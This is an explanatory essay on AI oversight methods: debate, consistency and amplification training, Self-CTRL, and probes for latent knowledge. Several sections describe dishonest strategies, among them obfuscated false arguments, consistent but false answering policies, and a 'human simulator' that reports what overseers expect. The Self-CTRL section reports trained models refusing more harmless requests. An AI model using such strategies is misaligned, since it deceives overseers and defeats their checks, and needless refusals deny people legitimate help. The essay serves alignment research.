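The four lines have the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. The function p(x₁, x₂) is 1 if line x₁x₂ is suspicious and 0 if it isn't. If only line 10 is suspicious, then p(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂) gives the right value for all four lines. The four values sum to the number of suspicious lines, which is 1, but the prover claims it is 0. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

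1. The verifier asks for a polynomial in x₁ alone, the sum of p(x₁, 0) and p(x₁, 1). The true one is x₁. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends the constant polynomial 0. The verifier checks that the degree is at most 1 and that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total of 0. They do.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of x₁. The true polynomial has the value 37 there, but the prover's has the value 0. The prover is now committed to the claim that p(37, 0) + p(37, 1) = 0.
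3. The verifier asks for p(37, x₂) as a polynomial in x₂. The true one is 37(1 − x₂), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 37. The prover sends 0 again, which again passes the check.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 58, and computes p(37, 58) without the prover's help. The result is 37 × (1 − 58) = −2,109, which is 12 modulo 101. The prover's polynomial gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

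This path has one step per level, like the inspector's, but at each step the verifier chooses among 101 numbers instead of two branches, and most of those numbers correspond to no line in the log. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false polynomial agrees with the true one on at most one of the 101 numbers. A lying prover therefore passes both rounds with probability at most 2/101. In general, this probability is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in its variables, divided by how many numbers the verifier can choose from. A log with 1,024 lines needs ten variables, so if the verifier chooses among a billion numbers, a lie goes undetected with probability at most one in 100 million.

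The protocol works because p is a polynomial of low degree, so changing one line of the log changes p at almost every point outside the log, and a random point is very likely to reveal the change. The verifier still has to compute p at one such point. This is quick here because p has a short formula, but for an arbitrary log the verifier would have to read every line.

Ordinary questions have no such points outside the log. A security engineer can judge whether line 10 looks suspicious, but there is no line (37, 58) to show them. The polynomial could define an answer at that point, but computing that answer would require the engineer's judgement of every real line. Li and colleagues think it implausible that methods of this kind will carry over to human judgement, because someone would have to be able to "read the code" behind that judgement.

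Chen and colleagues give a protocol that needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Nobody knows how to put opinions about transit design into that form, although it can be done for a database. Human answers are also imprecise, and a protocol that tolerates imprecision may still need a low-degree polynomial, as the one in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues does, even though it allows for rounding errors.

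### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Somebody who knows where the flaw is may be able to choose a path to it when a random path would miss it. Ten correct choices lead from the top of the tree to the false leaf. This is the hope behind *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One model defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, a second model picks the claim it thinks is wrong, and after several rounds a person judges one small claim.

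*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics problems, with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

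They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses an unrelated-looking statement A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things: A, and "if A then F". Together they imply F, so the composition is valid. Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, "if A then F" is false, because F is false. Otherwise, A is the false one. The opponent can't tell which case holds. The debater can split either assertion again with a new 50% statement B. To defend A, for example, the debater asserts "if B then A" and "if 'if B then A', then A". A false assertion splits into one true and one false assertion, and a true one splits into two true ones. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of which is false, and the opponent has no reason to suspect any one more than the others.

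RSA-2048 is a more familiar example. Fast tests show that this very large number is not prime, but its factors are unknown. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime could divide the possible smaller factors into 1,024 ranges and assert, for each range, that it contains no factor. An opponent who could reliably identify the false assertion would be well on the way to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. They found no similarly distinctive feature in the dishonest physics arguments.

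Honest arguments can look much the same. In one pair of honest arguments about physics, Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of each tree and already had around 30 nodes. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of 96% and about 100%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which was probably too much to ask. An honest debater may sense that an approach is misleading because they have solved many similar problems, but that intuition is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

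A reply under the post applies the problem to amplification, where it takes the form of a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. It isn't always possible to tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

In the factoring case, the consistency check detects a conflict. A model that has run a primality test answers directly that the number isn't prime. If it treats the 1,024 ranges as equally likely to hold the factor, its best answer for any one range is that there is no factor there, which is right for 1,023 of them. Combining these answers gives "prime", which contradicts the direct answer. But distillation would train the model to give the combined answer, which is false.

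Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough to search or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They had no fix for this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, avoids it by making the debaters write out the entire argument and having people judge only a small, fixed number of steps. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI system can be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge.

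### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. In the July 2026 version of their paper, which has three more authors, the two players are called Alice and Bob. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. Human judgement settles the subclaim at the bottom, and Alice gains or loses in proportion to how far off Bob's estimate was.

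Each round also includes a consistency check on Bob's estimates. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 30%, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 80%. Alice gains from the difference if she predicted that 30% was too low, and loses if she predicted the opposite. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ every round, so Bob loses more when a false estimate is exposed later than he gained from it earlier.

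Bob can say that exactly one of the 1,024 ranges contains a factor and that each has a 1/1,024 chance of being that range. Alice doesn't know which it is either, so she can't reliably find a range where he is far off. She earns almost nothing from the subclaims and loses the argument that the number is prime.

But Bob can say the same about an honest argument. If Alice supports a true claim with 100 true subclaims, all of them needed, Bob can insist that exactly one is false without knowing which. He then gives the claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 99%. He is completely wrong about the claim, but Alice can't point to any subclaim where he is off by more than one percentage point. The protocol therefore needs ρ-stability. In a stable decomposition, small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim, so Bob has to be badly wrong about some subclaim that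 Alice can point to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her decomposition is ρ-stable, being honest guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. If she uses any other strategy, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can limit her average payoff to that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. The second result doesn't require stability. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues make the same point in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), and add that the protocol isn't much use if most of the questions people care about lack stable decompositions.

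Nobody has shown that real questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in empirical science, but not in mathematical proofs, for which they suggest proof-checking software. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The current version uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

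The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by a procedure that can't be run, because each step needs the true answers. His size grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them. An honest Alice must also estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as another open problem. All of this assumes that the human answers at the leaves are good enough. As Irving notes, theories of debate start from a computation that would give a safe answer if someone ran it in full.

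### What the 2026 results add

Li and colleagues, including four of the revised paper's six authors, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice states an answer for every subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers, and she loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice falsely claims a majority based on 66 of 99 studies, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported, so Bob can find one about a quarter of the time by picking at random, without knowing anything about drugs.

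He catches a lie over d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For three levels of two-thirds votes, this bound is about 1/64, so roughly 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching a lie in a tree of 970,299 leaves. This guarantee holds for every individual question, and Alice does best by being honest, whatever Bob does.

For the tree of 1,024 leaves in which everything is needed, ρ is 2 and there are ten levels, which again gives the inspector's 1/1,024. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgements only by asking for them. A checker needs at least 922 judgements under their bound to be right 95% of the time on such a tree, provided the leaf questions are all different. A method that used some knowledge of how people judge might need fewer judgements, but they leave open what it would be.

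No test of prover-estimator debate on language models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July version still treats the design of such experiments as an open question. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a theoretical paper from February 2026 that assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, also lists debates between real language models as an open problem. Earlier experiments found some benefit from looser forms of debate with language models as judges, but they didn't use Bob's probabilities or the payoffs that the 2025 proof depends on.

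## Whether training changes the answer or the subanswers

When a model's direct and decomposed answers differ, consistency training can remove the disagreement by changing the direct answer, the subanswers or both. The consistency check passes in all three cases. Unlike debate, this training does not search for the mistake behind a wrong answer.

Suppose a city builds a tram line in two stages, which cost 2 and 3 billion. A model gives both costs correctly but answers 9 billion when asked directly for the total. Amplification adds the two costs and trains the model to give the correct total, 5 billion. A method that is free to change all three numbers might instead produce stage costs of about 3.33 and 4.33 billion and a total of about 7.67 billion, which are consistent with each other but all wrong.

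### Two losses for one disagreement

Training adjusts a model in small steps that reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from its target. For numerical answers, the one-way loss of amplification is

L = (M(q) − sg[A(q, M(s₁), …, M(sₖ))])²

and the symmetric consistency loss is

L = (M(q) − A(q, M(s₁), …, M(sₖ)))²

The two losses differ only in sg, the *stop-gradient*. It doesn't change the value of the loss, so both losses are (9 − 5)² = 16 for the tram line. But each training step is based on the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. With a stop-gradient, everything inside the square brackets is treated as a constant when the gradient is calculated, so training can reduce the loss only by changing M(q).

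Under the symmetric loss, lowering the total helps as much as raising either part by the same amount. If training can adjust the three answers separately, it moves them all at the same rate until the gap of 4 has closed, so each moves by 4/3. This is the smallest correction that makes them agree, measured by the sum of the squared changes.

Text answers can't be subtracted this way, but the one-way version is easy to set up. Christiano and colleagues compute the amplified answer first, store it with the question, and train the model on the pair, so training doesn't change the stored answer.

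### Which side is more likely to be wrong

Now suppose the model gets the total right, at 5, but puts the second stage at 7 instead of 3. The parts add up to 9, so amplification trains the model to move its total from 5 toward 9. The table compares both cases by the sum of the squared errors of all three answers.

| | Total | Parts | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total, before training | 9 | 2 and 3 | 16 |
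| After the one-way update | 5 | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| After the symmetric update | 7.67 | 3.33 and 4.33 | 10.67 |
| Wrong part, before training | 5 | 2 and 7 | 16 |
| After the one-way update | 9 | 2 and 7 | 32 |
| After the symmetric update | 6.33 | 0.67 and 5.67 | 10.67 |

The symmetric update reduces the squared error in both cases. It always does so for a sum, because the true answers are consistent and moving the model's answers to the nearest consistent set brings them closer to the true ones. But it also spreads the error to answers that were right. The one-way update removes the error if the total was wrong, but doubles the squared error if a subanswer was wrong. In this example, it does better on average than the symmetric update only if the total is the wrong answer more than two thirds of the time.

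The one-way update therefore assumes that the parts are more reliable than the parent. This is often reasonable, since decomposition is meant to produce easier questions. Shin and colleagues give a sufficient condition: composed answers are more accurate than direct ones if the probability that at least one subanswer is wrong, plus the error rate of the composition rule, is below the error rate of the direct answers. With two parts that are each wrong 5% of the time and a valid rule, the composed answer is wrong at most 10% of the time, which is an improvement if the direct answer is wrong 30% of the time. With ten such parts, the bound rises to 50% and no longer guarantees an improvement. The condition also concerns average accuracy, so even an update that meets it will overwrite some correct answers.

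The assumption held in the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. On a task that applies the same permutation many times, the amplified answers stayed more accurate than the direct ones throughout training. However, the hand-written rules for this task were valid.

Christiano returned to the difference in his 2021 exchange with Uesato. He wrote that consistency checks seem worse than amplification because training might adjust the subanswers to fit the answer, whereas amplification is meant to adjust only the answer to fit the subanswers. He added that he wasn't sure this was a key distinction. The distinction probably matters less in his French example, where a model that mistranslated a word to support its claim about the writer's tone would do worse on the questions the trainers could check. Training would not discourage the mistranslation if nobody could check the subanswers.

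### Subanswers that drift anyway

Even with the stop-gradient, a training step meant to change only the answer can also change the subanswers, because the same parameters produce both.

In the earlier example, the total is 9 and the correct parts are 2 and 3. If each part moves a tenth as far as the total, in the same direction, then training the total down also lowers the parts, and so lowers the target. Training settles at a total of 4, with parts of 1.5 and 2.5. The answers now agree but are all wrong, even though the parts started out right and the one-way loss doesn't directly train the parts. If each part instead moves half as far as the total, the sum of the parts falls as fast as the total does, so the gap stays at 4 and the numbers fall without limit.

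Christiano and colleagues took the subanswers from an average of the model's versions over about the last 1,000 training batches, instead of from the current version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. Averaging should slow the drift but can't prevent it, because the average eventually follows the model. In the tram example, a frozen copy of the model would give 2 and 3 for the parts until the total reached 5. A newer copy would then give 1.6 and 2.6, and later copies would bring the total close to 4 again.

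A source of correct parts outside the loop would stop the drift. In the 2018 experiments, the decomposer could get the correct answers to certain basic questions, such as whether two points in a network are connected, instead of the model's answers. Shin and colleagues mix the composed examples with *replay*, further practice on the simple problems the model learned first. If replay held the tram parts at 2 and 3, the one-way update would bring the total to 5 and leave it there.

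### The same choice in value learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, offers much more experience with this choice. Many such programs estimate the *value* of an action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. Neighbouring values should satisfy the *Bellman equation*, which in its simplest form is

Q(now) = r + γ Q(next)

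Here Q(now) is the value of the current action, r is the reward it brings, and Q(next) is the value of the action after it. The discount γ is a number below 1, commonly 0.99. Q(now) corresponds to the parent answer and Q(next) to a subanswer. The difference between the two sides is the *Bellman error*. *Residual-gradient* methods reduce this error by changing both values, while *semi-gradient* methods hold the right-hand side fixed and change only Q(now).

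Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compared a method of each kind on five simulated robots. Each method estimated the values of an expert controller's actions from recorded data, and the researchers measured the true values by running the controller. Both methods did fairly well when the data came from the expert itself. With data from noisier versions of the expert, the semi-gradient method was more accurate on every dataset, even though its Bellman error was usually far larger.

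The gap was extreme for the humanoid robot with the noisiest data. The residual-gradient method reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were off by 63% of the average true value. The semi-gradient method had a Bellman error of about 484, and its values were off by 10%.

One reason is that errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. If every value is 1 too high and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each value is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the Bellman error averages 1, although the values are no further from the truth. Fujimoto and colleagues show that with this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

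The other reason is missing data. Suppose no action ever earns a reward, so every true value is 0, and the data contain the step from a first state to a second but nothing about what happens afterwards. Values of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second still satisfy the equation, because 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100. The second state is like a leaf question that nobody has checked. A residual-gradient method can set its value to whatever makes the first state's value satisfy the equation.

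A semi-gradient method cannot do this directly, but it needs good targets. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a one-way step reduces the largest value error in the dataset if γ times the largest error in the targets is smaller than the largest error in the current values. As with the tram line, the parts must be more reliable than the parent. They also cite earlier work in which poor targets made semi-gradient values diverge, as the tram costs do when the parts move too far with the total.

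The loss that the semi-gradient method minimises is no better an indicator of accuracy than the Bellman error, so holding one side fixed improves the training but not the check. In value learning, the rule for combining rewards and later values is valid by definition, and with complete data only the true values satisfy it, whereas a decomposer's rule is not guaranteed to have either property.

### Rules and behaviour in Self-CTRL

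A method from June 2026 makes the choice of side an explicit setting. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, compare a language model's stated rules with its behaviour, not an answer with subanswers. In one conversation the model describes how it handles a certain kind of request, and in another it responds to a request of that kind. A scoring function rates how well the description fits the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The loss has two parts:

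L = λ L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) L(explanation)

With λ = 1 training targets only the behaviour, with λ = 0 only the explanation, and with λ = 0.5 both.

In the first experiment, the correct answers are known. Pres and colleagues trained a model to generate flips for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. The model also learned to state the probability for 50 of the coins, but saw only flips for the other 50. Consistency training then used 40 of the coins for which it had seen only flips, and changed only the stated probabilities. On these 40 coins, the R² between the stated and true probabilities rose from −0.40 to 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. On the ten coins left out of consistency training, it reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had learned the other 90 probabilities from correct examples.

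The researchers had good reason to trust the model's flips, which it had learned from the true coins. To keep the flips from drifting, they recorded some before training and penalized the model for moving away from them. The penalty matters because the score was the likelihood of the flips under the stated probability. A model free to change both could get the best possible score by stating that every coin always lands heads and producing only heads.

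In the second experiment, the explanations were safety rules and the behaviour was the model's response to sensitive requests. Eight jurors, each a language model prompted with a different moral outlook, judged whether the response followed the rule. One user asked the model to read applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help, and no juror thought the response followed the rule. After behaviour training, the model refused. After explanation training, it still offered to help, but its rule now covered only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. All eight jurors thought the response followed the rule in both cases.

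The jurors had instructions to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request, but they accepted one about credit card hacking and suicide methods when the request was to give an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities.

Behaviour training cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test, from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. To test the explanations, Pres and colleagues had a different model read each rule and write requests that the rule implied the trained model would refuse. The original model refused 36% of such requests, and the model with trained explanations refused 92%. Part of this gain may come from narrower rules, since a rule that mentions only explosives and suicide leads to test requests that most models would refuse anyway. Such a rule can still be useful for predicting what the model will do, though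 it is less useful as a standard for what the model should do.

Training both sides gave intermediate results. Harmful requests succeeded 3.5% of the time, and the rules predicted behaviour somewhat less well than those from explanation training alone. These runs needed safeguards against trivial agreement, where, for example, a model says it refuses every request and then refuses every request.

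The method worked less well on a second model, Qwen3-8B, which rarely refused anything in the training data. A vague rule about refusals could score as well as a precise one, because almost no response tested it. The jury's scores improved, but the rules did little to help an outside model predict what Qwen3-8B would refuse. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the boundary of each rule, so that the data include both refusals and compliance.

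## False answering policies that pass consistency checks

The advice to add more varied test cases suggests a broader hope that, with enough consistency checks, only the truthful way of answering would pass them all. Whether this is right depends on which false *answering policies* (complete rules for answering every question) could also pass.

### Reversing every answer

Suppose three security engineers review a line in a server log, and the line counts as suspicious if at least two of them flag it. A decomposer asks the model whether each engineer flagged the line and takes the majority. If the true subanswers are yes, yes and no, the correct answer is yes. A model that reverses every answer gives no, no and yes for the engineers, and no for the line. The majority of its subanswers is also no, so it passes the consistency check with four false answers. The model would pass with any three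 subanswers, because reversing every vote reverses the majority.

A model that reverses every yes-or-no answer can fail the consistency check when the rule for combining subanswers is "and". Suppose a backup is safe if it is both complete and encrypted, and a particular backup is complete but not encrypted. The model answers that it is incomplete, encrypted and safe. These answers are inconsistent because an incomplete backup isn't safe under the rule. Reversal still passes when both true subanswers are the same, so the check can detect it only if some test cases have one yes and one no.

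The general condition concerns any *relabelling* π, a one-to-one swap of possible answers. Write π for the relabelling of answers to q, and πᵢ for that of answers to its subquestion sᵢ. If a model passes the check on q, the relabelled model passes it too, provided that

A(q, π₁(a₁), …, πₖ(aₖ)) = π(A(q, a₁, …, aₖ))

for all subanswers a₁ to aₖ. In words, relabelling the subanswers and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then relabelling. Mathematicians say that the rule *commutes* with the relabelling. If it does so at every question, relabelling the true answers produces a false policy that passes every check.

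| Composition rule | A relabelling that survives | One that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | Reverse every answer | Reverse only the subanswers |
| Sum | Double every number | Add 1 to every number |
| Product of positive numbers | Square every number | Double every number |
| Largest of several numbers | Any change that keeps their order | Any change that reverses their order |

The last row matters for risk ratings. If a decomposer rates a transit design by its worst risk, a model could understate every risk by half and still pass the consistency check.

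Using several rules together helps catch false policies, because a relabelling must commute with all of them to pass. Doubling every number passes a check on sums but fails a check on products. For example, a plot of 20 by 30 metres has an area of 600 square metres. With every number doubled, the sides are 40 and 60 metres, which multiply to 2,400, but the stated area is 1,200.

Even if every relabelling of this kind were ruled out, false leaf answers could still pass, as in the server log. In the backup example, a model can reverse just its two leaf answers and combine the results correctly. However, whether this policy passes depends on where the splitting stops. If another decomposer splits "Is the backup complete?" into questions about two halves of the files, and only one half is missing, the reversed answers about the halves no longer combine into the reversed answer about the whole.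 Overlapping decompositions can therefore catch errors that a single tree would miss.

### Isolated points or every level of inaccuracy

Christiano and Uesato disagreed in 2021 about which policies would remain after many checks. In the French experiment from *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the trainers can't tell whether claims about tone are true, but they can require them to be plausible. Christiano expected stricter checks to push the model towards either "telling the truth or bullshitting very convincingly."

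In a comment under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Uesato warned that there were already many examples where training for plausibility had produced answers that were plausible but not necessarily correct. Stricter checks might hide the problem without removing its cause.

Christiano replied with a geometrical picture in which every possible policy is a point in an enormous space. Without any checks, training has to hit the single honest point. Requiring policies to pass all plausibility checks might leave only a set of isolated points. Training would then have to find the honest point among these, and honesty might be the easiest to learn. He added that this picture was too optimistic if taken literally, but that the remaining space would be much smaller than the original.

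Uesato disagreed that the points would be isolated. He thought the checks would remove some dimensions of the space but leave honesty badly underdetermined. A completely honest policy would pass, but so would one he called "coherent-but-often-inaccurate" and policies at every level of inaccuracy in between.

Christiano asked what such a policy would be. He argued that a model has to do a lot of work to give coherent answers, and that most of that work requires it to understand what the words mean to humans.

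Arithmetic gives an example of each picture. Suppose a model multiplies every number in its answers by the same factor c. If the checks involve only sums, any c passes, so the model can be wrong by any amount, as Uesato's picture suggests. If the checks also involve products, c must satisfy c² = c, so the only solutions are two isolated points, the truth (c = 1) and answering zero to everything (c = 0). Answering zero is much easier to learn, but one question with a known non-zero answer would exclude it.

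The continuous range of consistent false policies returns if the model can use different factors for different kinds of quantity. It could overstate every length by 10% and every area by 21%, and the product of two lengths would still match the area. The model would have to keep track of units, which is slightly more work than using one factor throughout but not difficult.

A coherent but inaccurate policy for judging tone could be to take sarcastic sentences literally. The model's answers would match the words' dictionary meanings, and it could make this mistake on a tenth, half or all of the sarcastic sentences. Whether one writer is being sarcastic usually has little bearing on whether another is, so checks within single sentences wouldn't rule out any of these error rates. Christiano's more elaborate checks would connect sentences to each other. Trainers could ask about the same French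 construction in several contexts, or have the model explain in English what makes a sentence sound angry and judge whether the explanation is sound. These checks would probably catch a model that ignored sarcasm at random, but they might miss one that had a consistent but mistaken theory of it.

Christiano's most demanding version keeps adding checks until the answers look coherent to a person "no matter how they investigate it". The model would then have to pass new checks as well as those used in training. Uesato compared this to eliminating failures by adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it on them. He was pessimistic about both approaches.

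Uesato put the chance of a negative result from the experiment above 80%, and the chance that plausibility checks would work without help from correct answers on other topics below 1%. He cited earlier attempts to train models to summarise text with less careful human raters. Christiano objected that these attempts were not a fair test, because nobody had asked several questions about the same text and checked that the answers agreed. Uesato granted that nobody had "really tried". Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

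Another commenter pointed out that the experiment's result might be hard to interpret. In the commenter's hypothetical example, 10% of a model's answers are coherent but wrong after training on correct answers about tone, compared with 17% after training only for coherence. The gap would not measure dishonesty alone, because the correct answers would also have taught the model more about tone. Christiano said he would tentatively count such a result as negative.

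He also worried that a positive result might not generalize, because honesty may be unusually easy to learn in this case. In training, a language model has already read text that resembles honest explanations of French sentences, but not text that resembles convincing false ones. It would have no such text to learn from on questions that no human can answer. He suggested testing a model that has read nothing about the video game StarCraft but plays it and explains what is happening.

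### A model that predicts its overseer

A model could answer with whatever it predicts its overseer would conclude. This false policy is coherent without any careful construction. Christiano's post calls it the *instrumental policy* and describes it as telling humans what they want to hear. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a December 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines it under the name *human simulator*.

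In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through a camera. As the system predicted, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows it. A truthful model would report what the system predicts has happened to the diamond, while a human simulator works out what somebody watching the video would believe and reports that.

A decomposer might ask whether the video shows the diamond and whether the camera is working properly, and conclude that the diamond is there only if both answers are yes:

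| Question | Truthful model | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the video show the diamond? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the camera working properly? | No | Yes |
| Is the diamond in the vault? | No | Yes |

Both models pass. The simulator's answer about the camera is wrong, but it is the answer the overseer would have given.

The overseer can add another check, such as asking whether a scale under the diamond still registers its weight. If the scale would reveal the theft, an accurate simulator predicts that the overseer will find out and correctly answers no to the last question. If the thief has left a stone of the same weight, the simulator still answers yes. Whatever check the overseer devises, the simulator can answer as the overseer would after applying it. It fails the check only if it predicts the overseer badly or if the overseer's own considered answers would fail.

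Further checks therefore reduce wrong answers even from a perfect simulator, because the overseer it predicts is better informed. But they can't remove an error that the overseer would still make after every available investigation.

The 2021 report considers several other proposals:

- AI assistants could help the overseer understand what is happening. The simulator would then predict the assisted overseer, and the two could still be wrong about something that the guarding system knows but nobody can explain to a person.
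- Training could favour simpler models, on the theory that a simulator needs a whole model of a human. But a truthful model has to translate the system's concepts into human ones, which could be more complicated if the system thinks about the world very differently.
- Training could favour faster models, because reproducing a person's reasoning takes time. Translation may be slow too, and a simulator could reuse calculations that the guarding system has already made.
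- Training could penalise a model for relying on the predicted video, which is what the human would see. A simulator could avoid the penalty by working out from the thief's actions what the video will look like.

The last three proposals examine how the model produces its answers instead of checking the answers against each other. The objections to them describe worst cases, because the report's goal was a method that would work even then. These objections don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator.

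In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano was unsure whether it would be easier for a model to learn to report its beliefs or to reuse its ability to predict humans. Language models already predict human writing, so predicting human judgements is not unusual for them. He didn't expect the problem in models like GPT-3 but thought it would eventually become severe.

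Amplification deliberately trains the model to imitate the overseer, so a perfectly distilled model simulates a person who has the subanswers. This is harmless where the person reaches the truth. Uesato's optimism about amplification rested on the hope that people could answer all or nearly all important questions if AI systems summarised the arguments and guided them through subquestions. If people still get some important questions wrong with this help, the model may represent the correct answers internally and still learn to give the person's mistaken ones.

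### Looking for truth inside the model

A different approach is to search the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, instead of using its outputs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, introduced a method for this called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It relies on the idea that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

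The property it uses is negation. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researcher writes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No" and records the model's activations on both. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations, assigns each text a probability p of being true. Training adjusts the probe, and not the language model, to reduce

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

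summed or averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second makes the probe choose a side, because otherwise it could give 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

The probe is trained without labels showing which answers are correct, but a reversed probe, which gives 0 to a true statement and 1 to its negation, also has a loss of zero. Reversing both answers keeps them consistent with each other. Burns and colleagues assume they can tell whether the probe is reversed by checking whether its accuracy is above 50%.

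Many policies besides reversing every answer also pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any way of dividing the questions into two groups achieves the best possible loss. Let h(q) be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest. If p(yes) = h(q) and p(no) = 1 − h(q), the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero however the questions are divided, for example by whether they have an even number of letters.

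With 100 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰ such divisions, about 10³⁰, and all of them have zero loss because negation connects each question only to its own opposite. The answer to "Are cats mammals?" does not constrain the answers to questions about trams or films, so the probe can reverse its answers to any set of questions independently of the rest.

Their second theorem extends this to probes that give intermediate probabilities. Any probe can be made to produce any target division of the questions, with no change in loss, by replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its verdict differs from the target. To prove this, they had to correct the original loss, which unjustifiably favors low probabilities. For instance, replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02, although the probabilities are no more consistent.

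The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can't represent every division, and the division it learns depends on the prompt, the language model and the training procedure. Christiano's argument about isolated points could therefore still apply, and the truth might be the easiest of the surviving policies to learn. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments for this reason, to see what the probes learn in practice.

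### Banana, shed and Alice

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods separated positive reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing. The two other methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word. CCS's results varied with the random starting values of its probe, but in a substantial number of the 50 runs it identified the word with 100% accuracy.

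Ordinary datasets don't contain such a feature, so the next experiment used a more realistic one. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it stated her randomly chosen opinion of whether the review was positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and this time CCS did so more consistently across runs. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

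A third experiment described Alice's general outlook without giving her opinion on any particular text. The task was to classify short texts by topic, and her outlook affected her answers only on texts about companies. Almost half the CCS probes learned her answer on those texts, but they did relatively well on the other topics.

The activations still encoded the sentiment of the reviews in the second experiment. A plot showed two large clusters, one for each of Alice's two opinions, each containing smaller groups for positive and negative reviews. The methods found the most prominent feature, which happened to be the right one with the ordinary prompts.

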